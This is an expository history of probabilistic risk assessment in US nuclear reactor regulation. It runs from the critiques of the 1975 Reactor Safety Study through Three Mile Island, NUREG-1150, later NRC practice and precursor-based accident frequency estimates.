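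The difference mattered most for boiling-water reactors. Rasmussen's team had found that most of these reactors' risk came from transients, a finding that depended heavily on how often the shutdown would fail. If every core melt at Peach Bottom had begun with a failed shutdown, making that failure five times likelier would have had its maximum effect, raising the plant's estimate from 3 in 100,000 to 15 in 100,000 per reactor-year. With the EPA's factor of ten, the maximum would have been 30 in 100,000, or about 1 in 3,300. Either change would have been serious, and the larger one would have exceeded the study's error factor of five, but both are far smaller than the factor of 500 in the example of the three rods.

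The analysts also used the square-root method for earthquakes, and made a second mistake by not accounting for how many pairs of safety systems could fail together. They concluded that earthquakes added little to the risk. T. Hsieh and David Okrent of the University of California, Los Angeles, started from different assumptions and found that earthquakes might add a significant amount. The reviewers thought no analysis was yet good enough to settle which conclusion was right.

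### Large and small errors

Some of the reviewers' complaints affected the numbers much more than others. The table gives the size of each effect that the reviewers or the EPA estimated.

| Criticism | Effect on the study's figures | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Failure of a boiling-water reactor's shutdown system | Too low | 4 to 5 times (NRC staff), 10 times (EPA) |
| Choice of cancer model | Possibly too low | 1.5 to 4 times |
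| Share of evacuations that go badly | Early deaths possibly too low | About 3 times |
| Log-normal curves that fitted the data badly | Either direction | At most 2 to 3 times |
| Moving 10% of each release category into its neighbours | Too high | Small |
| Fires, earthquakes and other shared causes | Probably too low | Unknown |
| Operators' ability to improvise | Too high | Unknown |

Some of the most obvious mistakes hardly mattered. Rasmussen's team fitted log-normal curves to almost everything, including data that did not look log-normal, and in some cases every data point lay on one side of the curve. But the fits were close enough that the reviewers accepted them as a summary of most of the data. They called the "smoothing" of the release categories "plain wrong", even though it raised the estimated risk, and added that there would have been an outcry if it had lowered the risk by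 the same amount. The reviewers saw the confusion over medians and means as a failure of explanation, because anyone who knows the curve can convert one into the other.

The health calculations left more room for error. Rasmussen's team assumed that a given dose of radiation adds a fixed number of cancers to the normal rate. If it multiplies the normal rate instead, older people would have many more of the extra cancers, because cancer is already more common among them. The estimate for all cancers together would then rise by a factor of 1.5 if the effect lasted 30 years and by a factor of 4 if it lasted for life. The larger increase falls outside the study's stated range for cancer deaths, which extended only to three times its estimate. The data could not show which model was right, and the reviewers were not biologists, so they criticised the team only for omitting the second model.

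In estimating early deaths, the team assumed that hospitals across the country would give careful treatment to everyone who needed it after the accident. With minimal treatment, about three times as many people would die. The reviewers thought careful treatment was likely, but nobody had planned it well or shown that hospitals could provide it on such a scale.

Rasmussen's team had expected most of the 100 reactors to be safer than the two it studied, but the reviewers pointed out that those two were better protected than many others against a failed shutdown. Peach Bottom had a device that automatically switched off its recirculation pumps in that event, which cut the calculated chance of a resulting core melt by a factor of ten. Many reactors did not have the device in 1975, and some still lacked it in 1978. Surry belonged to a class of reactors with unusually good protection against failed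 shutdowns. The team had not added any uncertainty to its estimates to allow for such differences.

### Why the error band mattered

The reviewers were more confident that the error bands were too narrow than about any of these corrections. The team had left some uncertainties out of the final calculation, including those about control rods and some of the ways the containment could fail. Elsewhere, it had derived a whole curve from a few data points.

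Okrent had asked in January 1977 whether the results would still be acceptable if the uncertainty was a factor of 30 or 100 in each direction. The size of the uncertainty matters even if the central estimate is right. The study estimated the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. With an uncertainty factor of five, the upper end is 1 in 4,000, so 100 reactors would have a core melt about every 40 years. At the upper end with a factor of 30, they would have one about every seven years, and with a factor of 100, one every two years.

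By 1978, operating experience could not yet rule out a core-melt frequency as high as 1 in 200 per reactor-year. The largest commercial reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years, and at that frequency they would still have had a 22% chance of running that long without a core melt.

### The Browns Ferry fire

Human error started the Browns Ferry fire on 22 March 1975, seven months before the NRC published the final study. Seven of the eleven valves that relieved pressure in the reactor failed early, and the other four failed after five and a half hours, so the operators could no longer keep the pressure low. Their only remaining source of extra water was a pump designed for a different purpose, which was too small to supply enough for long. The operators repaired the valves in time and shut the reactor down safely.

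Rasmussen's team had not identified fire as an important cause of accidents. In an appendix to the final report, the team calculated that once the fire had begun, the chance of a core melt was 1 in 300. To do this, they had to estimate the chance that the last four valves would have failed sooner, when the core was hotter and boiling off water faster. They assumed that the valves fail at random, at a constant average rate, and used the one observed time to failure, five and a half hours, as the average. On those assumptions, there was a 63% chance that the valves would have failed before they actually did.

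But the valves had failed from a common cause rather than at random. They worked by compressed air, and the operators had used them so often that the shared tank ran out. Lewis and colleagues compared the calculation to watching a car run for 250 miles on a full tank and concluding that it has about one chance in seven of going 500 miles on the next tank. They declined to say whether the estimate of 1 in 300 was too high or too low, because few of the important events in the fire had been random.

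The fire was evidence both that the study's risk estimate was too low and that it was too high. Builders had broken the rules for keeping the cables of different safety systems apart, so the real plant was less safe than its design. Standard failure rates for pumps and valves do not include that kind of mistake. But the operators saved the reactor by improvising, which event trees represent badly. The reviewers thought the study had probably given operators too little credit for this, but also suspected that it had missed some accidents operators could cause. They saw no easy way to weigh these two errors against each other.

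The reviewers were especially doubtful that the team had found all the important common causes. The team had looked for shared causes mainly on routes it had already selected as likely to lead to a core melt. A fire or an earthquake could make likely a route that the team had discarded as negligible. The reviewers therefore advised the NRC to concentrate on the events that start common-cause failures, most of which engineers could list and defend against. Since 1975 nobody had found a new route large enough to double or triple the total risk, but some reviewers had "a nagging uncertainty" that one would turn up.

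### Checking a report a foot thick

The *Reactor Safety Study* was nearly a foot thick and had no index. Some thirty pages of one appendix repeated thirty pages of the main report verbatim, and another appendix referred readers to both without mentioning that they were identical. The reviewers found it hard to follow a calculation through the volumes, and compared the task to searching for the verb in a German sentence. They considered this a major failing because other specialists could trust the results only if they could trace them.

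Few outsiders had the money and expertise to check such a large project, and many of those who did worked for the nuclear industry. Reviewers also had little time between the draft and the final version. When critics found problems, Rasmussen's team often responded poorly. Several critics asked it to label the summary's graphs "early fatalities" instead of "fatalities", since the graphs left out deaths from cancer, but the team did not respond.

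Two of its other replies were misleading. To defend fault trees, the team showed that the method's predictions had come within a factor of four of the observed failure rates in 50 cases. It did not mention that these cases were simple devices such as meters and switches, whose failure rate is just the known failure rate of a single part, so they did not test whether fault trees could predict the failure of a complex system. When critics raised the danger of contaminated groundwater, the team replied that radioactive strontium in a relatively small river would stay well below the legal limit, but the reviewers used the study's own figures and got ten times the limit.

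One company's reviewer counted 45 deficiencies in the draft and judged that 34 of them remained in the final version. The critics were also partly to blame for the poor exchange. The reviewers complained that in reactor safety a "peer comment" had come to mean anything that anybody wrote to anybody, which made the useful comments hard to find. Part of the NRC's staff had responded with what the reviewers called a "siege mentality".

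The Union of Concerned Scientists made a more serious accusation. Its director, Daniel Ford, told the reviewers that Rasmussen's team had deliberately excluded information that might show safety systems to be unreliable. E. Gilbert, a member of the team, had written memos about how to treat quality assurance, the inspections meant to catch bad construction. One option was to collect only evidence that the inspections worked, and the other was to examine the defects that inspectors had found.

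The reviewers rejected the charge of dishonesty because Gilbert had recommended the second option, but they strongly disapproved of the team for even considering the first. The team had also dropped a section on inspections from the final report, and told the reviewers that it was not relevant. Gilbert, however, told them he thought the decision was right because opponents of nuclear power could have misused the facts in the section. This suggests that concern about public reaction affected what readers saw, though it does not prove that the team falsified anything. Von Hippel dissociated himself from this part of the review.

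### Too high or too low

EPRI published a reply that compared the Lewis report with EPRI's own earlier reviews. It agreed with the panel on most points but disagreed about failed shutdowns and about whether the study's numbers were biased in one direction, which the panel had declined to say. EPRI concluded that the study had most likely overestimated the risk by a factor of 12, and that any underestimate was by less than a factor of 4.

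EPRI's corrections applied to the mean, but applying them to the core-melt estimate of 1 in 20,000 shows their scale. The most likely value becomes 1 in 240,000 and the worst case about 1 in 5,000. No one could have used operating records in the 1970s to tell these values apart. EPRI also had an obvious interest in a reassuring answer. Its own safety director, Loewenstein, had signed the panel's report, which took neither side.

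EPRI's finding that the study's error bands were too narrow by a factor of 13 is more persuasive, because it went against that interest. The industry and its critics therefore agreed that Rasmussen's team had greatly overstated how precisely it knew the risk. They disagreed about where the true value lay within the wider range.

The full panel did not adopt von Hippel's dissent about risk estimates far below the limit set by experience, but the NRC later included a version of it in its instructions to staff.

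### What the NRC withdrew and what it kept

The commissioners spent the autumn of 1978 deciding how to respond. At a meeting on 14 December, a staff member named Bunch told them that the staff could not agree on what the Lewis report meant, according to the unofficial transcript of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Briefing on Use of WASH-1400 by NRC Staff* (1978). People tended to read their existing views into it. Commissioner John Ahearne had understood Lewis to mean that the uncertainties were too large to use the numbers at all, even to compare one risk with another. Most of the staff wanted to keep using the numbers with care.

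The Union of Concerned Scientists wanted the NRC to go much further. It argued that the study was discredited and that the NRC's belief that reactors were safe depended on it, so the agency had to reopen the question through formal rulemaking. Most of the staff disagreed that the study was discredited, because they still saw considerable merit in it.

The commissioners issued their statement on 18 January 1979. They accepted the panel's main findings, both the praise and the criticism, and agreed that the outside review of the study had been inadequate. On the same day Chilk (1979), in *Staff Actions Regarding Risk Assessment Review Group Report*, sent the staff detailed instructions on the commissioners' behalf. Together the two documents treated each part of the study differently:

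| Part of the study | The NRC's decision |
|---|---|
| Executive summary | Withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" |
| Overall risk of a reactor accident | No longer regarded the numerical estimate as reliable |
| Probabilities of particular events | Barred staff from using them as the principal basis for any regulatory decision, but allowed careful comparisons of designs or requirements |
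| Ranking of accident sequences | Allowed staff to use it where the data were good enough |
| Model of deaths and other consequences | Barred staff from basing licences for individual sites on it until analysts had improved and tested it |
| Fault trees, event trees and PRA in general | Supported wider use in regulation |

The staff could still compare nuclear accidents with other dangers, but had to state how uncertain the figures were. They also had to say how hard it was to be highly confident in estimates "well below the values set by experience". This was close to von Hippel's dissent. The NRC would continue to distribute the study, but only with copies of the Lewis report and the new statement. It would also send both documents to everyone known to have received the original.

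People often say that the NRC withdrew the *Reactor Safety Study* in this statement. The confusion began within days, when Robert MacNeil opened his television programme by telling viewers that the NRC had withdrawn its endorsement of the report. Kendall, on the same programme, called the statement a repudiation of the study's central findings. John Taylor of Westinghouse, which built reactors, insisted that the NRC had not withdrawn its endorsement and would use the techniques more effectively.

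Taylor was right about the techniques, but he left out the NRC's loss of confidence in the overall risk figure. Kendall was right that this figure was central to the public case for reactor safety. MacNeil's version was too broad, because the commissioners formally withdrew only their endorsement of the executive summary. They kept the study in circulation and told their staff to make more use of its methods. Lewis, also on the programme, said the review meant that people knew less about how safe nuclear power was, not that it was less safe than they had thought.

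The statement left the NRC needing another way to reassure the public. It had used the study's overall risk estimate for that purpose, though it had never formally based licensing on it. On 22 January Gilinsky (1979), in *Commission Statement on the Reactor Safety Study*, told his fellow commissioners that interest from Congress and the press made it urgent to explain publicly why the NRC issued licences at all. He wanted the explanation to rest on the safety record, the review of designs and construction, and close monitoring of operating experience. The staff had until 30 June to write detailed procedures for using risk assessment, but the Three Mile Island accident happened in March.

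## 1979 to today: how reactor regulation took the method back

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, pumps stopped feeding water to the steam generators of Unit 2 at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. In a pressurised-water reactor like this one, the steam generators remove heat from the closed circuit of water that cools the core, so that water began to overheat. The reactor shut down automatically, but nuclear fuel keeps giving off heat long after the chain reaction stops.

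Backup pumps should have taken over, but they delivered no water because of an unauthorised maintenance procedure, according to Bartel. As the pressure rose, a relief valve opened to let off steam. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open even though the control panel indicated that it had closed. Cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours.

Emergency pumps had come on to replace the missing water. The operators judged how full the circuit was from a gauge on a tank near the top, but steam forming elsewhere pushed water up into that tank. The gauge read high while the core was losing water, so the operators cut back the emergency pumps. When steam made the main coolant pumps vibrate, the operators shut those down too. Part of the core melted, but the melted fuel stayed inside the reactor vessel, and people outside the plant received no significant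 dose of radiation.

### How much the study had foreseen

| What happened | How Rasmussen's team had treated it |
|---|---|
| Loss of feedwater forced a shutdown | Ranked such transients among the important causes of core melts |
| A relief valve stuck open | Ranked small losses of coolant as the likeliest cause of a core melt at Surry |
| Operators cut back the emergency pumps | Ranked human error as important, but listed no sequence at Surry in which operators turned off pumps they needed |
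| Part of the core melted | Assumed that a core melted entirely or not at all |
| Little radiation reached the public | Expected most core melts to do little harm outside the plant |

The stuck valve is the best evidence in the study's favour, because it drained the reactor as a small broken pipe would. Regulators had concentrated on large breaks, after which the pressure collapses and automatic low-pressure pumps can flood the core. After a small break, the pressure stays high and the operators have to rely on pumps that deliver much less water.

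According to the Rasmussen team's figures for Surry, a core melt had a one-in-three chance of starting with a small break and a one-in-twenty chance of starting with a large one. One accident is a very small sample, but this one was of the kind the team had ranked most likely.

The NRC could have acted on this ranking earlier. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues complained that neither its researchers nor its regulators were giving enough priority to transients, small losses of coolant and human error. *Failing the Grade* (Lochbaum, 2000), a Union of Concerned Scientists critique, quotes an NRC official, Robert Bernero, making a similar point in 1983. He thought the nuclear community had become preoccupied with using risk assessment to show that reactors met a safety goal. It had neglected using risk assessment to find out what to fix, the use that had anticipated an accident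 like this one.

The claim that the accident vindicated the study is weaker for the exact sequence of events. Surry had a Westinghouse reactor, while Three Mile Island had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor with a different type of steam generator. Rasmussen's team had mostly counted the ways operators might fail to do something necessary, such as realigning the cooling system after a pipe break. At Three Mile Island, the operators did something harmful because they had misunderstood the state of the plant. The Lewis panel had suspected that the study missed some accidents operators could cause, so the accident also supported the study's critics.

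It also weakened some reviewers' argument that a major accident route missing from the study would have produced recognisable precursors by 1978. In September 1977 a relief valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with the same make of reactor, and the operators had cut back the emergency cooling there too. The reactor was running at low power, and they found the open valve in time. Waiting for precursors is a good way to test a risk study only if somebody compares each incident with the study's list of accident routes.

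None of this supported the study's overall probability, which had made a core accident so early in the industry's history look very unlikely.

### The inquiries and the slow return

The historian Thomas Wellock writes in the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study: The Birth, Death and Rebirth of PRA* that probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) was dead for two months. Tom Murley, who later ran the NRC's reactor regulation office, recalled that the commissioners' January 1979 statement had "a chilling effect on the staff". Two inquiries into the Three Mile Island accident then recommended using the method again.

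In April 1979, President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, to investigate the accident at Three Mile Island. It recommended ongoing studies of the probabilities and consequences of reactor accidents, including small losses of coolant and accidents with several failures, "with particular attention to human failures". It wanted the NRC to use the results to plan for recovery and to identify plant changes worth making.

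The NRC set up the second inquiry itself, under Mitchell Rogovin. His group criticised the agency's reliance on design-basis accidents and proposed quantitative risk assessment as a supplement. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General, the group also noted that the techniques had improved since 1975 but that the NRC had been slow to use them. Neither inquiry recommended reinstating the overall risk figure.

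After the accident, the NRC first revised its rules in the traditional way, without risk calculations. Meanwhile, its research office funded work on the gaps that the Lewis panel had found. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory developed a method for earthquakes, and Sandia National Laboratories studied fires and human error. The NRC was much slower to change its rules. Rasmussen's team had identified a total loss of electric power as an important route to a core melt in 1975, but the NRC did not issue a rule on it until 1988.

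Plant owners began to commission studies of their own reactors. The owners of Zion, near Chicago, and Indian Point, near New York City, were among the first, and both sites had unusually large populations nearby. Their analysts examined earthquakes and fires in much more detail than Rasmussen's team had. *Three Mile Island Unit 1 Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Garrick, Iden and colleagues, 1987) modeled that site's undamaged reactor for its operator. Because each of these studies covered a specific plant, no one had to assume that two reactors could represent a hundred.

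Some of the industry still wanted to use the method for reassurance. In 1981 it began a programme that, according to Bartel, aimed to prevent new rules on severe accidents. By 1984 the programme had concluded that such accidents were extremely unlikely and would release less radioactivity than earlier studies had calculated, and that the risk to the public was far below the NRC's interim safety goals. Wellock argues that risk assessment recovered because it was "freed from the promotional pressure" of proving reactors safe, which describes the NRC's work better than the industry's.

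By 1984 the method had regained much of its standing, even though its estimates had become less reassuring and less precise. That year the NRC published a survey of the risk studies completed so far. Its staff reported a typical estimate of about one severe core-damage accident in 10,000 reactor-years, twice the average in the *Reactor Safety Study*. The stated uncertainties had also grown. They were about a factor of ten for accidents that began inside the plant, before allowing for doubts about the models themselves, and a factor of 10 to 30 in either direction for accidents that began with an outside event, such as an earthquake. The staff acknowledged that there was too little data for anyone to check the totals directly.

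### Deciding how safe is safe enough

Kemeny's commission also influenced the NRC's decision to say how much risk it would accept, a question that the Environmental Protection Agency had raised in 1976. The NRC published safety goals for a trial period in 1983 and adopted a final version in 1986. There are two goals for people living near a plant:

- Their risk of being killed promptly by a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of their risk of dying in other accidents.
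- Their risk of dying from a cancer caused by the plant should be no more than 0.1% of their risk of dying from cancers with other causes.

For motor accidents alone, 0.1% of an American's yearly risk of death was about 1 in 4 million. The first limit is somewhat higher because it counts every kind of accident. The *Reactor Safety Study*'s figure for prompt deaths near a plant, 1 in 5 billion, was less than a thousandth of that limit. By that estimate, reactors easily met the goal, but no one was still willing to rely on it.

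The NRC avoided that argument. In 1983 the commissioners said that their existing rules already protected the public adequately. They advised caution in comparing risk studies with the goals, because the studies used inconsistent methods and had large uncertainties. In the 1995 policy statement described below, the commissioners confined the goals to judgements about general requirements for reactors, "with appropriate consideration of uncertainties", so a plant's owner could not get a licence simply by calculating a low enough risk.

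The goals were also hard to apply in practice, because they are about deaths and most risk studies stop before estimating them. A Level 1 study estimates the frequency of core damage, a Level 2 study adds the release of radioactive material, and a Level 3 study adds the harm to people. By 2000, Lochbaum reports, the NRC had received Level 3 studies for only a handful of plants. The agency mostly relied on core damage frequency, which is easier to calculate but doesn't measure how many people an accident would hurt.

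### The five-plant study

The NRC replaced Rasmussen's study with *Severe Accident Risks* (1990), which engineers usually call NUREG-1150. It reanalyzed the Surry and Peach Bottom plants and added Sequoyah in Tennessee, Grand Gulf in Mississippi and Zion in Illinois, using 15 more years of operating records and research.

Where data were lacking, the NRC used expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting probabilities from specialists. Panels examined the evidence on a question, such as how much pressure a containment building could withstand. Each expert then gave a range of possible values and said how probable each part of the range was. The analysts combined these answers and carried them through the calculation, so disagreement among the experts widened the final range. For common-cause failures, by contrast, Rasmussen's team had often reduced two bounds to a single number,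 even when one was a million times the other.

The NRC Office of the Inspector General summarises the results as a core-melt probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 per plant per year. The 1975 estimates of 6 in 100,000 for Surry and 3 in 100,000 for Peach Bottom both fall within that range. Bartel says the new results were similar to the old ones but showed the plants to be somewhat safer. This agreement is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than a count of accidents would be, because both teams used the same basic method and could have overlooked the same things.

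The report's main chart shows both a mean and a median for each plant, which made it harder for readers to confuse the two as they had in 1975. In a note, the NRC advises caution about any core damage frequency below 1 in 100,000 because of the method's remaining uncertainties. This warning is a milder version of Frank von Hippel's dissent from the Lewis report, since the NRC still published such numbers.

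Opinions still differ on how complete the 1975 list of accidents was. Robert Budnitz, who had served on the Lewis panel, said forty years later that the list had captured every important sequence and that the frequencies were "more or less right". The 1990 analysts, however, wrote that experience had revealed failures that engineers had not recognised as well in 1975, including leaks through reactor coolant pump seals and hidden dependencies between systems. They also knew of new ways operators could rescue a plant during an accident. The 1978 reviewers had expected both kinds of error, some understating the risk and others overstating it.

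Outsiders had much more influence on NUREG-1150 than on Rasmussen's report. The NRC published two drafts, and two outside committees reviewed the second and advised the agency to publish the report. Herbert Kouts, another former member of the Lewis panel, chaired one of the committees. Taylor sent the commissioners a volume of comments on the drafts with the staff's replies (*Final Version of NUREG-1150, Volume 3*, 1991). Critics could now see whether the agency had answered them, which had been difficult in 1975.

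The study also led the owner of Zion, one of the plants it described, to promise changes that would make some of the worst accident sequences less frequent. NRC staff proposed to account for those changes in the study's final version.

### Using the method beside the old rules

In 1988 the NRC asked the owner of every plant to look for weaknesses particular to that plant. It wanted owners to learn which accidents were most likely at their plants and, where necessary, to change the equipment or procedures. The owners could choose their method, and according to Lochbaum they all chose probabilistic risk assessment. The first request covered only accidents that began inside the plant, but the NRC later added fires, earthquakes and other outside events.

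There were now more studies, but they were still inconsistent. In 1991 the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards complained that the staff treated uncertainty differently from case to case and were inconsistent about how pessimistic to make their assumptions. A working group spent two years on the problem and reported that the agency needed better guidance, training, methods and data.

The commissioners responded in August 1995 with a policy statement. They wanted the staff to use PRA more in all regulatory matters, as far as the methods and data allowed, and in a way that "complements the NRC's deterministic approach", meaning the older rules based on design-basis accidents. PRA also had to support "defence in depth", the principle of adding layers of protection in case earlier ones fail. For example, reactors have a containment building in case emergency cooling fails, and evacuation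 plans in case the containment fails too.

The statement allowed the staff to use PRA to remove unnecessarily strict requirements or to justify new ones. The commissioners also asked for realistic estimates and for supporting data that the public could examine.

GAO's *Strategy Needed to Develop A Risk-Informed Safety Approach* (1999), testimony from Congress's auditors, shows how this could work at one plant. The plant had to maintain about 635 valves and 33 pumps to the NRC's standards. Its owner calculated that 515 of the valves and 12 of the pumps contributed little to the risk. It also found 25 other components that were high-risk but got no special attention under the existing rules. Concentrating on the remaining valves and pumps and these 25 components could save the owner money and might make the plant safer. In 2004 the NRC adopted a voluntary rule that let owners sort equipment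 in this way.

Regulatory Guide 1.174, which the NRC published in 1998, applies the same idea to changes in a plant's licence. An owner who wants to test a pump less often, for example, calculates how much the change would raise the core damage frequency. The guide limits this increase and allows smaller increases at plants whose frequency is already high. The owner must also show that the plant would keep its layers of defence and safety margins, and monitor the effects afterwards.

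Estimating the increase in risk avoids some of the problems with estimating the total. Suppose a plant's calculated core damage frequency is 50 in a million per reactor-year, and testing a pump less often would raise it to 51. If the analysts have overlooked an accident route that doesn't involve the pump, the total is wrong but the increase of 1 in a million is still right. But if all their failure rates are too low, and every accident frequency should be ten times higher, the true increase is 10 in a million. The proportional increase is still 2%, but the guide limits the absolute increase, so regulators need reasonably accurate failure rates.

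### The critics in 2000

Lochbaum, a nuclear safety engineer, thought the studies were too poor for this kind of use and that the NRC was relying on them to reduce tests and inspections. His two main complaints were unrealistic assumptions and missing standards.

The analysts assumed that plants always met the NRC's requirements and that their designs had no faults, although owners reported more than a thousand violations every year and hundreds of design faults. They assumed that ageing did no damage and that reactor vessels never failed, and they left out the used fuel stored in pools at the plants. Most of these assumptions make the total too low. Some could also distort the ranking, because a design fault can disable a pump and its backup together, as the builders' mistakes with cables did at Browns Ferry.

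For evidence on standards, Lochbaum compared similar plants. Wolf Creek in Kansas and Callaway in Missouri had the same design, but Callaway's analysts calculated that some events were 10 to 20 times more likely to damage the core than Wolf Creek's analysts did. The estimates for Indian Point's two reactors differed by more than 25%, which is unsurprising when the uncertainty is a factor of ten. The Watts Bar plant in Tennessee is a more troubling case, because changes to the analysis moved the result by more than the error factor that Rasmussen's team had claimed. Its owner first calculated that an accident there was about 13 times as likely as at Sequoyah, which had the same owner and a similar design. Recalculation cut that ratio to 2, a change by a factor of more than six.

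These objections came from an opponent of nuclear power, but GAO had reported some of the same problems the year before. Neither the NRC nor the industry had a standard for the quality of a risk assessment. Inspections of 26 plants had shown that some owners did not have accurate records of their own designs, which analysts need to draw correct fault trees. One owner had shut down its D.C. Cook plant because of the findings.

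After the inspections, the NRC took enforcement action at five plants but planned no more inspections of this kind, because it concluded that the industry had no serious safety problems. The agency's chairman thought this conclusion was too broad. The NRC did more on standards, working with the American Society of Mechanical Engineers on a shared standard and issuing Regulatory Guide 1.200 in 2004, on how to show that a risk assessment is good enough for the decision it supports. Engineers from outside the plant now review each model against the standard, and the owner must address the gaps they find. These reviews can catch an unusual assumption at one plant but are less likely to catch a mistake that the whole profession makes.

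### Current practice

The NRC now uses PRA throughout its work on reactors, but it has never replaced the older rules with a numerical test. Many plants use a fire-protection standard that combines risk models with engineering requirements. In 2012 an NRC report recommended that the agency formally adopt a single framework for managing risk, but the commissioners had not acted on the recommendation by 2016. Bartel expected the change to be gradual because most of the existing requirements are prescriptive and the NRC cannot replace them quickly.

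The agency's largest recent project, a Level 3 study of a whole site, partly addresses Lochbaum's complaints about used fuel and missing consequences. It covers two reactors, their connected fuel pools and used fuel stored in dry casks. Earlier studies had treated each reactor as if it stood alone. For this one, the analysts looked for anything the reactors share, then estimated a "coupling factor" for each dependency, roughly the chance that the trouble at one reactor also affects the other.

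As with the two pumps, a small coupling factor between reactors can greatly increase the chance that both fail. Suppose each of two reactors has a core damage frequency of 1 in 20,000 per year. If their accidents are independent, both will have one in the same year about once in 400 million years. If one accident in ten also damages the second reactor, the frequency rises to about 1 in 200,000 per year, which is 2,000 times higher.

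The project's analysts warn that this study reflects the plant's design and operation as of 2012, and that the plant has changed since then.

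## What Chernobyl and Fukushima did to the estimates

On 26 April 1986, reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded during a test. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the power at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, and three of its reactors melted down. With Three Mile Island, that made five badly damaged cores at commercial plants in about 15,000 reactor-years worldwide, or one per 3,000 reactor-years. Risk studies of American plants typically gave a rate of about one per 20,000. Critics concluded that the studies were far too optimistic. The NRC answered that nobody should judge an American plant by the worldwide average.

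### How far one accident should move an estimate

An analyst who has calculated an accident frequency and then sees an accident needs a way to combine the two. Siu and colleagues use a standard one, the gamma-Poisson rule. It assumes that accidents happen at random at some constant average rate, and it describes the analyst's uncertainty about that rate with a lopsided curve called a gamma distribution. Two numbers, a and b, fix the shape of the curve, and its mean is a/b. After k accidents in T reactor-years, the mean becomes

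(a + k) / (b + T).

The rule treats the analyst's starting belief, or "prior", as if it were a record of *a* accidents in *b* reactor-years. The larger *b* is, the more real experience it takes to change that belief.

A month before the Three Mile Island accident, Hendrie (1979) told Congress that commercial plants in the United States had run for about 440 reactor-years. Suppose two analysts had both started from the *Reactor Safety Study*'s average of 1 in 20,000, one much more confident in it than the other.

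| | Confident prior | Diffuse prior |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | 1 and 20,000 | 0.1 and 2,000 |
| Mean at the start | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Mean after 440 reactor-years without an accident | 1 in 20,440 | 1 in 24,400 |
| Mean after 440 reactor-years with one accident | 2/20,440, or about 1 in 10,000 | 1.1/2,440, or about 1 in 2,200 |

The accident doubles the first estimate and multiplies the second by nine, because the second analyst had taken the possibility of being badly wrong more seriously. The chance that the true frequency was higher than 1 in 1,000 was about 1 in 500 million under the first analyst's confident prior but about 1 in 180 under the second's diffuse prior, which was high enough that the accident could make that possibility realistic.

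Rasmussen's team was more confident than either analyst. If its error factor of five covers 90% of a gamma curve with the same mean, then a is about 1.4 and b about 28,000, and the accident raises the estimate only to about 1 in 12,000. The Lewis panel had been certain that the study's error bands were too narrow. Because of that overconfidence, even an analyst who applied the rule honestly would have changed the estimate very little after an accident.

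An analyst with a diffuse prior can overreact to a single accident. If the true frequency was 1 in 20,000 reactor-years, there was still a 2% chance of an accident in those 440 reactor-years, and the second analyst would have been misled by bad luck. Each analyst's estimate would return to its starting value only after a total of 20,000 reactor-years without a second accident.

### Scoring the near misses

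One accident provides very little data, so the NRC looked for more data in incidents that had stopped short of an accident. The Lewis report had recommended analysing such precursors with the methods of the *Reactor Safety Study*, and the agency started a programme to do so in summer 1979. Minarick and Kukielka (1982), in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, screened about 19,400 reports of events at American plants between 1969 and 1979. They examined 529 in detail, classed 169 as precursors and judged 52 of those significant.

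For each precursor, they used event trees to estimate how likely severe core damage had been, given what had already gone wrong, a figure now called the conditional core damage probability. If a plant had lost its outside power, they calculated the chance that its remaining safety systems would fail too. If someone had found a safety system broken while the plant was running normally, they multiplied the number of mishaps expected while it was out of order by the chance that the backups would fail.

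In the simplest version of the method, the analyst adds these probabilities and divides the total by the number of reactor-years. Three incidents with probabilities of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 in 500 reactor-years would give 0.111/500, or about 1 in 4,500 per reactor-year, even though no core had been damaged.

Minarick and Kukielka's estimate for the 1970s was between 1 in 590 and 1 in 220 per reactor-year, which is 34 to 90 times the average in the *Reactor Safety Study*. Three Mile Island accounted for about half of the estimate. The other large contributions came from the Browns Ferry fire and a 1978 instrument failure at Rancho Seco in California. In a preface, William Cottrell, whose centre at Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran the work, warned that the figure might be two or three times too low or ten to a hundred times too high.

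The parts of the calculation agreed much better than the total. Many of the failure rates for individual safety systems were within a factor of ten of those Rasmussen's team had used. Minogue (1983), in *Interim Research Information Letter 136*, a memo from the NRC's head of research, attributed much of the remaining difference to common-cause failures and subtle interactions that risk models could not yet represent.

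The industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations replied in September 1982 that Oak Ridge's estimate was thirty times too high. Dividing by thirty gives a range of 1 in 18,000 to 1 in 6,700, much closer to Rasmussen's figure. Some of the institute's objections were reasonable. It argued that the event trees were too generic to reflect the equipment at real plants, that some of the incidents did not belong on the list, and that operators deserved more credit for improvising. After hearing from several reviewers, the Oak Ridge analysts lowered their range slightly, to between 1 in 770 and 1 in 290.

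Two of the institute's other choices are harder to defend. It counted reactor-years up to 1982 but added no precursors from after 1979, which lowers the estimate regardless of how safe the plants were. It also reduced its estimate to reflect repairs made after Three Mile Island. Those repairs matter for the risk in 1982, but the study was estimating the risk in the 1970s.

Minogue similarly thought the precursor results were "not inconsistent" with the published risk studies, which averaged about 3 in 10,000, once Three Mile Island, Browns Ferry and Rancho Seco were left out. But those were the three incidents most likely to reveal a problem with the studies. He was more persuasive about what precursors are good for. He trusted them most to show which accident sequences mattered, next to reveal sequences that the risk models had missed, and least to estimate the overall frequency, which had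 attracted most of the attention. Rancho Seco, where the reactor cooled too fast, was arguably one of the missed sequences.

The next study covered 1980 and 1981. The estimated frequency fell from 1 in 430 for the 1970s to about 1 in 6,000 (Sattison, 2004, *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*). Part of this fourteenfold fall is due to the absence of another Three Mile Island. Excluding that accident would roughly halve the 1970s figure, leaving a sevenfold fall. Sattison advises against reading a trend into the later reports because the NRC kept changing its models and its rules for selecting events.

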